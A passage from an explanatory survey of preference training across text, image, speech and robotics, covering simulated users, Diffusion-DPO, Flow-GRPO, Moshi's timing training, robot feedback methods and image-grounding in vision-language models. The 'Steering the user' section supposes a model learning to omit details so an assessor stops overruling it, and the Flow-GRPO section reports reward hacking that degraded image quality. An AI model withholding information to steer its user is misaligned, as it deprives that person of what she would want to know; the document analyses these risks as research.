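CollabLLM, MultiSessionCollab and AssistanceZero all depend on a model of the user, and critics can object that real people behave differently. A simulated user answers every question patiently, so asking has little downside beyond the extra tokens. A busy assessor may ignore the question or close the program. Training against the simulator would therefore teach the model to ask too many questions. CollabLLM does ask unnecessary questions, though the simulator may not be the cause.

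Mehri and colleagues dropped coding problems from the benchmark after finding that their simulated users did not behave as intended on them. They also note that the simulated users state preferences that real users often show indirectly. In Minecraft, the researchers could imitate recorded players in a small world with clear rules. An accurate model of how people write reports or question a diagnosis would be much harder to build.

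All three projects also tested their systems with real people, and the results were in the same direction as those from the simulations. This is reassuring, but the tasks were short and the researchers chose them. People who depend on the outcome of a task might check more, give up sooner or rely on the assistant in ways that the simulations did not include.

### The price of a long interaction

Replacing the simulator with people would be expensive. Wu and colleagues paid $10 for each conversation, about the cost of 33 comparisons for LLaVA-RLHF. The conversations took 28 minutes on average. For InterMT, 30 people worked full time on annotation, even though models had written the conversations.

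Simulation adds to the cost of training. If a developer compares two replies at each of five turns and simulates three continuations of each reply, each two turns long, a single training conversation requires 60 additional turns. Supporters of judging single answers can reasonably argue that the same money would buy many more labels. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues accept that evaluations of single answers are easier to scale and repeat, and propose adding trajectory training to them.

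### Which reply deserves the credit?

Suppose the model gives nine useful replies and one misleading one, and the assessor catches the mistake and finishes a good report. If the only reward comes at the end, a simple algorithm makes all ten replies more likely, including the misleading one. Such errors average out over enough conversations, but developers have few long conversations.

CollabLLM's simulation reduces the problem by comparing replies to the same message. The conversation up to that point is identical, so a difference in the average result comes from the reply or from chance in the simulation. This works because a simulated user can restart from the same point, whereas a real assessor who has already answered a question cannot react as if nobody had asked it.

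Labels on individual turns also make it easier to tell which turns contributed to a result, and they were easier for InterMT's judges to learn. But a rater who labels a question before seeing the answer has to guess whether it was worth asking, and this weakness led researchers to turn to whole interactions. Labeling the question after the conversation ends avoids the guesswork, although the rater may then blame a sensible question for a bad result that had other causes.

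### Steering the user

Some researchers treat complementarity as a problem of organizing the work, solved by deciding who does what and when to check. In the chart example, routinely sending disputed charts to a second reader might help more than any new reward. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues reply that the model's behaviour affects what people notice, check and delegate, so training and organization cannot be treated separately.

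That influence is also a risk, because a model rewarded for the final result can raise its reward by changing the person's behaviour in ways they never agreed to. If the assessor tends to overrule the model when it is right, the model might learn to leave out details that would make her doubt it. Her reports could then be more accurate on average, which would raise the trajectory reward, but she would be signing them without information she would have wanted. To prevent this, the reward would have to include a penalty for leaving out that information, even when the report turned out well.

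## Whether the method carries over to image generation, speech and robots

Preference training needs several outputs to compare and a probability for each one that it can raise or lower. A language model provides both, and an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Models that produce pictures, speech or movement often lack a usable probability, and their outputs can also be good or bad in ways that a written answer cannot, such as starting too early.

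### Why a generated picture has no simple probability

Some image models write pictures as tokens. An and colleagues list Emu3.5 and Janus-Pro among the models that do this, and the product formula still works for them. The difficulty arises with diffusion models, and with the closely related flow-matching models that now dominate image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps until a picture appears. Many noisy paths can end in the same picture $x_0$, so its probability for a prompt *c* is a total over all of them:

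$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\, dx_{1:T}$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a realistic picture, and DPO needs it for both pictures in a pair.

Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023) found a substitute in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, usually called Diffusion-DPO. Developers train a diffusion model by mixing a known amount of noise into a picture and having the network predict that noise. Let $e_\theta(x)$ be the squared error of this prediction for a picture *x*. Roughly speaking, a model with a lower error on a picture is more likely to produce it. In Diffusion-DPO, people choose between two pictures made from the same prompt, and the errors replace the log-probabilities:

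$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\, \log \sigma\Big(-\kappa\big[(e_\theta(x_w) - e_{\text{ref}}(x_w)) - (e_\theta(x_l) - e_{\text{ref}}(x_l))\big]\Big)$$

Here κ combines β with the number of steps and a weight for the noise level, and the average runs over noise levels and samples of noise. The derivation applies DPO to whole denoising paths instead of finished pictures. Because −log σ is convex, averaging the loss over single steps gives an upper bound on the loss for the path. The derivation then replaces the model's own paths with noisy versions of the finished pictures, so the final loss approximates that upper bound.

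Suppose the reference model's error is 0.20 on both pictures, and the trained model's error is 0.18 on the chosen picture and 0.21 on the rejected one. The bracket is then −0.02 − 0.01 = −0.03. With κ at 50, the loss is −log σ(1.5) = 0.20, down from 0.69 before training. The loss would also fall if the model got worse at both pictures, as long as its error rose more on the rejected one.

### Adding randomness so that reinforcement learning works

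Diffusion-DPO learns from existing preference pairs, while GRPO needs fresh samples and the probability of each step that produced them. A flow-matching model does not readily provide those probabilities. It learns a velocity $v_\theta$, which describes how a picture changes as it turns into noise, and generates a picture by following that change backwards. The starting noise determines every later step, so GRPO has no alternative steps to explore.

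Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, make every step random. Let *t* run from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture, and let δ be the length of a step. The new step is

$$x_{t-\delta} = x_t - \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\delta + \sigma_t\sqrt{\delta}\,\epsilon$$

where ε is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ controls how much of it enters. If $\sigma_t$ is zero, this is the ordinary step. The expression $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the original noise, so the random step removes a little more of the old noise and adds some new noise. In the continuous version of the process, the two changes balance, and the noisy pictures at each *t* have the same distribution as before.

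Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution with a known centre $\mu_\theta$, so its probability is easy to compute. So is the penalty for leaving the reference model:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\delta}$$

From here on, GRPO works as it does for text, with a reward for each finished picture. For counting, the reward is one minus the relative error. If the prompt is for four giraffes and the pictures contain four, three, five and six, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. For lettering, the reward falls as more characters need correcting, so a sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" gets a reward of 0.75.

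Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way and tested it on GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, colours and positions.

| GenEval category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 50% | 95% |
| Position | 24% | 99% |
| Giving each object its own colour | 52% | 86% |
| Overall | 63% | 95% |

The reward came from the same automatic detectors that GenEval uses for scoring, so these gains partly reflect training on the benchmark's own scoring method. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark whose prompts have different objects and relations, the score for positions in the picture rose from 0.29 to 0.54 and the score for numbers from 0.59 to 0.68, while the score for texture fell slightly. The model also learned something general about counting. After training on two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48 percent of the time, up from 13 percent.

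Sampling is slow because each picture takes many steps. Liu and colleagues used 10 steps in training and the usual 40 afterwards. This made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward, so rough pictures are evidently good enough to compare.

*Wan-R1* (2026) extends Flow-GRPO to video with checkable rewards, sampling a group of videos from one prompt and one starting image. It saves less on sampling than Flow-GRPO, using 30 steps in training and 50 in evaluation. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026) applies the method to cleaning up noisy speech recordings and adds randomness only during a window of early steps. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids the random conversion. In Flow-GRPO, every step that led to a picture receives the same advantage, even if only one of them added the fifth giraffe. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) addresses this problem.

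### Rewards for pictures and the loss of variety

Object detectors can count the giraffes in a picture but can't predict which picture people would prefer, so Liu and colleagues used PickScore, a reward model trained on a large set of human choices between pictures made from the same prompt. Like reward models for text answers, PickScore combines different reasons for a preference into a single score, in this case visual quality and how well the picture matches the prompt. Video models must also produce smooth motion, physical realism and consistency from frame to frame, and Liu and colleagues expect these goals to be hard to balance.

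They trained with and without the KL penalty to see how the rewards affected the pictures. With the GenEval reward, both versions reached 95 percent. Without the penalty, however, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77, a clear case of reward hacking. With the penalty, it fell only to 4.01.

With PickScore as the reward and no penalty, the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical results. The quality measures did not show this problem, as image quality stayed about the same and the aesthetic score rose. Adding the penalty preserved the variety, and the PickScore was almost as high (23.31, compared with 23.41 without it).

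The training objective explains this narrowing. Its ideal policy multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the model uses ten styles equally often and raters slightly prefer one, so its reward is 0.5 higher. At β = 1, this style's share rises from 10 to 15 percent. At β = 0.1, it rises to 94 percent. Each picture's reward is calculated separately, so a twelfth picture in the favourite style gets as high a reward as the first. The KL penalty preserves variety only by keeping the model near its starting point.

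This loss of variety matters most to people who use a model to explore. A designer who asks for twelve versions of a poster wants to see different directions. If all twelve share one style, she may settle on it without knowing what else was possible, even though each poster would score well. Someone who needs a single attractive picture in a hurry loses much less. These effects on users are inferences, because Liu and colleagues examined pictures and automatic scores, not people at work. Their experiment shows that preference training can destroy variety and that a suitable penalty can largely prevent this, though training then takes longer.

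### Preferences about when to speak

In a spoken conversation, a correct answer is a bad one if it comes at the wrong moment. If the insurance assessor dictates "The number plate is…" and pauses to look, an assistant that starts talking has interrupted her. Moshi, an open model from the French laboratory Kyutai, is full-duplex, meaning that it listens and produces sound continuously, so it has to decide at every moment whether to speak.

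Moshi handles three streams at once: the user's audio, its own audio, and the text of what it is saying. Each second of its speech takes 100 audio tokens and about 12 text tokens. The text stream includes padding tokens that fill the time between words, so it records when Moshi speaks as well as what it says.

*Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025) describes how preference pairs were built from live conversations with Moshi. The researchers transcribed the conversations with word timestamps and had a text model, Mistral Large 2, rate Moshi's replies for helpfulness, safety, accuracy, interruptions and other qualities. When a reply was bad, Mistral wrote a better one. If Moshi had interrupted the user, the preferred reply could be the same words delayed until the user had finished, and if Moshi had stayed silent too long, it was a reply at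 the proper time. A program also searched for timing faults, because language models do not judge timestamps reliably. A speech synthesizer then turned the new replies into audio.

The DPO loss needed two changes. It uses only the probability of the text tokens, $\pi^T$, with the audio as given, and it divides each log-ratio by the length of the reply:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]\big), \qquad d(y) = \frac{\log \pi^T_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi^T_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

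Preference training with a loss that excluded audio tokens raised Moshi's accuracy on spoken test questions from 36.1 to 39.2 percent. When the researchers included the audio tokens, accuracy fell to about 35 percent. They suggest that the chosen replies had better wording or timing but not necessarily better sound, so the audio tokens added differences unrelated to the preference.

They also tested how much each type of pair contributed. In the following table, pace is the number of words Moshi produced before reaching 20 padding tokens.

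| Training pairs | Questions answered correctly | Average on safety tests | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 70.9% | 21 |
| Better wording only | 36.7% | 67.7% | 27 |
| Interruptions only | 37.2% | 70.1% | 26 |
| Silences only | 39.4% | 77.2% | 89 |
| Final mixture | 39.2% | 77.8% | 51 |

Pairs about silence improved the answers more than pairs about wording. This may be partly because a model cannot answer correctly if it says nothing. The silence pairs also outnumbered the wording pairs by more than two to one, and Mistral had written their chosen replies, so Moshi learned content from them too. But they made Moshi talk much faster and longer, so the final mixture contains fewer of them.

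In conversations of about 30 seconds, human raters preferred the trained model on coherence, engagement and relevance. In longer conversations they still found it more engaging, but their ratings of coherence and relevance were mixed. Most of the training pairs corrected only the first bad reply in a conversation. The raters worked from transcripts, so they could judge wording much better than voice or rhythm.

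### Rewarding good timing by rule

Timing is easier to measure than helpfulness, so it suits checkable rewards. But replying promptly conflicts with waiting through a user's pauses. *FLEXI* (2025), a benchmark for spoken conversation, attributes Moshi's short delays largely to its tendency to start speaking before the user has finished.

In *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) use a separate reward rule for each situation. They cut short segments from recorded human conversations, have Moshi respond several times to one speaker's side, and train it with GRPO. During a pause, the model gets a reward only if it stays silent. When the speaker finishes or interrupts, a later reply gets a smaller reward.

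While the speaker is talking, the model should make short sounds such as "mm-hm" at the points where the human listener did. If the listener made four sounds and the model makes three, two of which match, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1/2. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, called the F1 score, which is 0.57 in this example.

Rules like these can produce replies that are fast but make no sense. The researchers therefore have a language model rate the relevance and naturalness of replies. They standardize this rating and the delay separately, then add the two resulting advantages. The loss again covers only the text tokens.

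Their results were good on Full-Duplex-Bench, a set of recorded tests. But *HiPLEX* (2026) tested the released version of the trained model and got a very different result for pauses.

| Test of Moshi | Speaks during a pause | Replies when the user finishes | Delay after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohashi and colleagues, before training | 45% | 74% | 1.38 s |
| Ohashi and colleagues, after training | 31% | 96% | 0.41 s |
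| *HiPLEX*, before training | 42% | 39% | 0.85 s |
| *HiPLEX*, released trained model | 100% | 99% | 0.53 s |

The pause figures come from synthetic recordings. In *HiPLEX*'s test, the trained model talked through every pause, so its quick replies may reflect the eagerness described in *FLEXI*. The two teams also disagree about the untrained model, which suggests that their test procedures differ. The faster reaction to interruptions appears in both tests, but the improvement in patience does not.

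Kyutai's *moshika rl seamless* model card adds that hand-written rules become harder to manage as the number of behaviours grows. It also warns that the conversational style of the training data can affect safety.

A spoken reply can also have the wrong tone. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), researchers generated ten possible replies for each turn of recorded telephone calls and ten spoken versions of each reply, so they could compare different words or the same words spoken differently. One reward compares the emotion in the synthetic voice with the emotion in the human speaker's real reply. The rewards for meaning, sound and emotion yielded 165,700 preference pairs. These include preferences about the voice itself, which Wu, Mazaré and colleagues' pairs lacked. Because a full-duplex model produces its reply in short blocks, the researchers added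 up the blocks' log-probabilities and applied the DPO loss to the total.

### Comparing movements

For a robot, the output to compare is a trajectory of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. A judge watches two attempts at a task and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model carries over, with the rewards of all the steps added together:

$$P(\sigma^A \succ \sigma^B) = \frac{\exp \sum_t r(s^A_t, a^A_t)}{\exp \sum_t r(s^A_t, a^A_t) + \exp \sum_t r(s^B_t, a^B_t)}$$

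The loss depends only on the total reward for each of the two attempts. Suppose a robot drops a block in one attempt and places it safely in the other, and the reward model scores the good attempt 2 points higher. The model might assign the whole difference to the moment of release or spread it over 100 steps at 0.02 points each. Both versions predict the label equally well, but only the first identifies what the robot should change. Early in training, both attempts are also usually so bad that the judge has no basis for choosing between them.

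*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses AI models throughout, including for the judging. GPT-4o judges each pair of attempts from numbers that describe the movement over time, and separately from selected video frames. The numbers show timing and jerky motion, while the frames show where things ended up. GPT-4o repeats each judgement with the attempts in different orders, and a majority vote decides the verdict. If the two verdicts conflict, weighted rules favour the frames when the attempts look very different, and the numbers when the motion differs more. If confidence in both verdicts is low, the pair gets no preference.

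To make early comparisons useful, a language model writes programs that produce reasonable first attempts. To locate the decisive moment, it takes a preferred trajectory and makes it worse with a small edit, such as a delay in closing the gripper. With $H_t$ equal to 1 at edited steps and 0 elsewhere, an extra loss compares the original trajectory $s^*$ with the edited one $s^{cf}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \sum_t H_t \log\big(1 + e^{\,r(s^{cf}_t) - r(s^*_t)}\big) + \sum_t (1-H_t)\big(r(s^*_t) - r(s^{cf}_t)\big)^2$$

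The first sum pushes the original's reward above the copy's at the edited steps, and the second keeps their rewards equal at all other steps. This is similar to training image judges with altered captions.

On eight simulated tasks, PRIMT did better than the other methods that use AI judges and came close to training with labels from expert-written reward functions. Giving the numbers and the frames to one model in a single request worked poorly, so judging them separately mattered. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini cut the cost by 94 percent and performance by 16 to 26 percent. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a real robot arm, which lifted and stacked blocks.

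These tasks have clear goals, and the researchers checked the labels against the expert-written rewards, not against people's choices. The results do not show whether GPT-4o could judge how a person would like a robot to move around them.

### Correcting a robot while it works

People can also correct a robot by taking over its controls. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trains a vision-language-action model, which receives camera images and an instruction and produces movements. The robot attempts a task, and a label records whether it succeeded. When the robot makes a mistake, an expert can steer it remotely to show how to recover. The training method, RECAP, uses these corrections together with ordinary demonstrations and the robot's own attempts.

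Copying everything would not work, because, as Physical Intelligence explains, a robot that imitates its own attempts learns to repeat its mistakes. RECAP therefore trains a value function *V* to predict how far the robot is from finishing, on a scale from −1 to 0. The advantage of an action compares the progress over the next *N* steps with what the value function expected:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

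Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes. Suppose the time the robot spends unfolding a box counts as −0.1, and the predicted value rises from −0.6 to −0.4. The advantage is −0.1 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.1, so the action went better than expected. If the value had risen only to −0.55, the advantage would have been −0.05.

The usual next step would be to raise the probability of good actions with PPO or GRPO. But this model generates its movements by flow matching, so its actions, like generated pictures, have no convenient probability. Instead of making the steps random, Amin and colleagues train the model on all the data by supervised learning and give it an extra input *I* that marks whether an action was an improvement. In operation, the robot asks for actions with the positive mark. The improved policy is

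$$\hat\pi(a \mid o, \ell) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o, \ell)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o, \ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o, \ell)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where ℓ is the instruction. Suppose the robot can grip a box by its edge or its side. Edge grips make up 20 percent of all recorded grips but half of those that went better than expected. At β = 1, the improved policy chooses the edge half the time, and at β = 2, it does so 80 percent of the time. A larger β moves the policy further from the reference here, whereas in the RLHF objective a larger β holds it back.

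Amin and colleagues report that RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. Their robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These figures come from the company that sells the approach, and the long runs are better evidence of endurance than of the effect of human corrections. Other teams have used more familiar methods where they could. Amin and colleagues mention an earlier project that applied DPO to human preferences for picking up and placing objects, but note that earlier robot models of this kind used discrete actions, which do have simple probabilities.

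In March 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) presented another method for the short, precise parts of a job, such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw. RECAP, by contrast, is designed for broad improvement over long tasks and needs large amounts of data.

### Feedback about several media and feedback through several channels

"Multimodal feedback" can mean feedback about something presented in several forms, or feedback that people give in several forms, such as speech and gesture. *PRIMT* uses the phrase in the first sense, since its AI judges examine a robot's behaviour as both numbers and pictures, and no person speaks, points or gestures. A person who compares two videos also gives feedback about a multimodal output, but the feedback itself may be a single click.

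People working together give feedback in several ways at once. Someone might say "not so hard" while pointing at a cup and pulling the robot's arm back. The words describe the problem, the gesture identifies the object, and the pull shows the correction. To learn from this, a model has to connect all three with the moment in its behaviour that they refer to.

RECAP uses one such channel, the expert's control of the robot. In the conversations with Moshi, users could show annoyance through their words or tone, but Wu, Mazaré and colleagues discarded the users' audio for privacy. The judging model received a timestamped transcript, and the synthetic voices used in training kept the pauses but lost much of the tone. Neither project, nor *PRIMT*, tests whether speech and gesture together would teach a model more than a simple comparison would.

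### What carries over and what each output needs

Comparing outputs for the same input works in every medium, and so does the Bradley-Terry loss. GRPO needs only a score for each output to calculate the advantage, so it works for videos as well as paragraphs. The frozen reference model also remains useful, and in image generation it also preserves variety.

| Output | How training gets around the missing or unsuitable probability | What the feedback has to add |
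|---|---|---|
| Pictures and video | Uses denoising errors or makes each step random | A check on variety across outputs, and on motion in video |
| Speech | Uses the text tokens that accompany the audio | Labels for timing, and separate ones for voice |
| Robot movement | Marks good actions and trains on them by supervised learning | Credit for single steps, and corrections at the moment of the mistake |

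Collecting the new feedback is harder than deriving the new mathematics. A rater can compare two pictures at a glance but has to listen to a spoken reply in real time, and a robot has to carry out each attempt before anyone can judge it. This strengthens the case for automatic rewards in speech and robotics. It also makes errors in those rewards harder to notice, as shown by the conflicting tests of how well Moshi waits its turn to speak.

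## Whether preference training makes a model use the image

Developers collect judgements of answers about images so that the model learns to rely on the images. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They used DPO to train two versions of Bunny-3B, a small open vision-language model, on the same 10,000 of the preference pairs that GPT-4V had rated for Silkie, one with the images and one without. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination test from the LLaVA-RLHF project, the version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

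The experiment covers one small model and 96 test questions. Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's average grade only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement that the images could have contributed to. But researchers have since found similar weaknesses in reward models and in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

### How a model can learn a preference from text alone

Suppose a photograph shows a parked motorcycle, and the question is what hangs from its handlebar. The chosen answer is "A blue helmet is hanging from the handlebar by its strap", and the rejected answer is "A bag". A rater has to look at the photograph to choose between them. But if the longer answer wins in nine out of ten training pairs, the model can learn to predict most choices without using the image. It can make long answers more likely for every picture, until it predicts a 90 percent preference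 for the longer one.

The loss on this pair then falls from 0.69 to 0.11. The gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to one minus the predicted preference, and that quantity has dropped from 0.5 to 0.1. The pair therefore has only a fifth of its original influence left for training the model to tell a helmet from a bag. Pairs in which the shorter answer wins still have a strong influence, but there are few of them.

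Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, express this by splitting the policy's preference into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid I,x)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}}_{\text{text}} + \underbrace{\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)}_{\text{image}}, \qquad \ell(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

Here ℓ measures how much more likely an answer becomes when the model has the image. The DPO loss falls as the sum grows, regardless of which part grows. *P²-DPO* (2026) adds that a preference pair gives the vision-related parameters a strong signal only if the chosen answer depends on the image much more than the rejected one does.

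Feng and colleagues also compared the internal vectors that LLaVA produces for original images and for copies with an important area masked. The two sets largely overlapped and still overlapped after DPO.

### Pairing one answer with two images

Wang and colleagues' method, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. The first keeps the answer the same and changes the image. With $I_w$ for the intact image and $I_l$ for a degraded copy, it is

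$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I_w,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I_w,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I_l,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I_l,x)}\right)$$

The answer about the blue helmet should become more likely with the intact photograph than with a copy missing the helmet. The answer's wording is the same with both images, so a general preference for long answers does not lower this loss.

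Wang and colleagues made the degraded copies by random cropping. Replacing the photograph with an unrelated one worked less well, probably because the two images were too easy to tell apart.

The second term is an anchor. DPO compares two answers, so its loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected one loses more. Suppose the log-ratio to the reference model is −5 for the chosen answer and −25 for the rejected one. At β = 0.1 the gap is 2 and the loss is only 0.13, although the chosen answer is now about 150 times less likely than before. The anchor applies to the chosen answer alone:

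$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I_w,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I_w,x)} - \delta\right)$$

With δ at 0, the default, this loss rises from 0.69 to 0.97 in the example and so pushes the probability back up.

### Fewer hallucinations, and sometimes fewer objects

The next table adds results from AMBER, a test in which models describe 1,000 images. People have listed the objects in each image, and coverage is the share of those objects that the descriptions mention.

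| Model | Hallucination, MMHal-Bench | Hallucination, AMBER | Coverage, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 58% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| + DPO | 56% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| + mDPO | 42% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| + DPO | 65% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| + mDPO | 54% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Ordinary DPO made LLaVA hallucinate more often on MMHal-Bench, while mDPO brought the rate slightly below its level before preference training. Bunny improved much more, but its coverage fell by 8 points. Some of its improvement may therefore come from mentioning fewer things, which would not help an insurance assessor who needs a complete list of damage. LLaVA's descriptions covered about as many objects as before and contained fewer false ones, so mentioning fewer things does not explain the whole effect.

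Bunny's average grade was higher with mDPO than with DPO, and about half of the difference came from questions with a false premise, like the one about the rider of the parked motorcycle. On these questions, Bunny's grade rose from 0.83 to 1.50 with DPO and to 4.17 with mDPO. On questions about an object's attributes, it fell from 3.92 to 3.25 with DPO and to 3.08 with mDPO. Each category has only about a dozen questions.

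The image term reduced hallucination more than the anchor did. Bunny hallucinated in 42 percent of answers with both, 48 percent without the anchor, and 53 percent without the image term.

### Later tests of image contrast

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, address a mathematical flaw in the image term that the developers of SymMPO, an earlier method, identified in 2025. The unknown quantity *Z*(*I*, *x*) cancels in ordinary DPO, but when the images differ, the difference between the two rewards also contains

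$$\beta \log \frac{Z(I_w,x)}{Z(I_l,x)}$$

The image term leaves this out, so its target is off by a different unknown amount for each pair.

Deng and colleagues avoid the problem by showing the model both images at once and telling it which one to answer about. The chosen and rejected answers then share the same input, so *Z* cancels again. To make the contrast harder, they have an image editor change a single detail of the photograph, such as adding a man to the motorcycle, and then rewrite the answer to match. The answer "Nobody is on it" is then right for the original photograph but wrong for the edited one.

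Deng and colleagues trained two 7B models from 2024 with several methods on the same edited data. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.40 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 62.02 | 66.24 |
| Deng and colleagues' method | 63.35 | 66.82 |

Image contrast helped both models, but it improved LLaVA-OneVision's score by less than a point over ordinary DPO. This may be because the edited answers differ in only a few words, so even ordinary DPO has fewer differences in style to learn from. The new method also lowered LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's score on spatial and other relations in AMBER from 74.5 to 70.5. Deng and colleagues note that only 828 of their 19,453 edits concern relations.

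In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a related method reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 54 to 36 percent, while coverage on AMBER fell from 51.0 to 46.7 percent. On the usual reading of their ablation table, the hallucination rate without the image term was 38 percent, so most of the improvement came from comparing answers. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and the researchers say they lacked the computing power to test the latest models.

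These results are evidence that image contrast modestly improves older open models. They do not show whether it would help a current model that already reads images well.

More sensitivity to images is not always better either. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images and texts that contradicted each other. Before preference training, the model mostly followed whichever came second. The researchers then applied DPO with 1,834 pairs that favoured the factual answer over a misleading image. The model followed misleading images less often overall, but it had learned to give images less weight rather than to work out which source was reliable. When the image came first, it relied on the text even more than before.

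### Reward models that can do without the picture

A reward model with the same weakness passes it on to every policy trained on its scores. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models based on InternVL2-8B on three sets of preference pairs. They removed the images during training, testing or both, and measured how often the reward model scored the right answer higher in new pairs from the same dataset.

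| Images | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| In training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| In neither | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A reward model with no image could still identify the corrected answer in 85.5 percent of RLHF-V's pairs, which is surprising because the corrections were meant to leave few superficial differences. The corrected answer was longer in 68 percent of pairs, but accuracy stayed high after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths. Perhaps the base model made the same kinds of mistake so often that the reward model could identify wrong answers by the base model's typical phrases.

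In POVID, the rejected answers are good answers with hallucinations added by a model. The additions often describe things beyond what was asked, so a reward model can learn to penalize any extra description. It then fails on pairs where the extra description is true.

The reward models' average accuracy fell from 91.4 to 68.1 percent on pairs from the other two datasets. To see how much of this drop came from relying on text, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only reward model chose correctly. The standard reward model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right, a difference they call shortcut-failure degradation. This measure may overstate the dependence on text, since some of the pairs the text-only model got wrong are probably badly labelled or hard for any judge.

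### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Li and colleagues use the text-only reward model to improve the standard one. The two train side by side, and the loss of the standard model on each pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the text-only model's loss on that pair and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$ is the loss of the model with images. In the pair about the helmet, the text-only model might give the chosen answer a 90 percent preference because it is longer, while the model with the image gives it 80 percent. The losses are 0.11 and 0.22, and the weight is 0.32.

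In another pair, the short answer "Nobody" is preferred to a long description of an imaginary rider. If the text-only model assigns the right answer a probability of 20 percent and the other model assigns it 60 percent, the losses are 1.61 and 0.51 and the weight is 0.76. This pair counts more than twice as much as the first. A mislabelled pair that both models get equally wrong receives a weight of only 0.5, which offers some protection against learning from bad labels.

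After training, developers discard the text-only model. Average accuracy rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent on unfamiliar datasets but fell from 91.4 to 90.2 percent on familiar ones. Versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6 to 7 points on unfamiliar data.

Li and colleagues also had their reward models pick the best of 64 answers that InternVL2-8B gave to each question. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, a single answer scored 43.4. Selection by the standard reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while selection by the reweighted one raised it to 44.5. This is evidence that the method makes a reward model more useful for selecting answers, though they did not train a policy on its scores in this experiment.

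### Learning from an answer key without seeing the question's image

A checkable reward does not depend on style or length, but it gives full credit to a correct answer that the model reached without the image. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, repeated the image-removal test with GRPO on geometry problems. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the real diagrams, with grey rectangles instead, or with no images at all. They then tested every version with the real diagrams.

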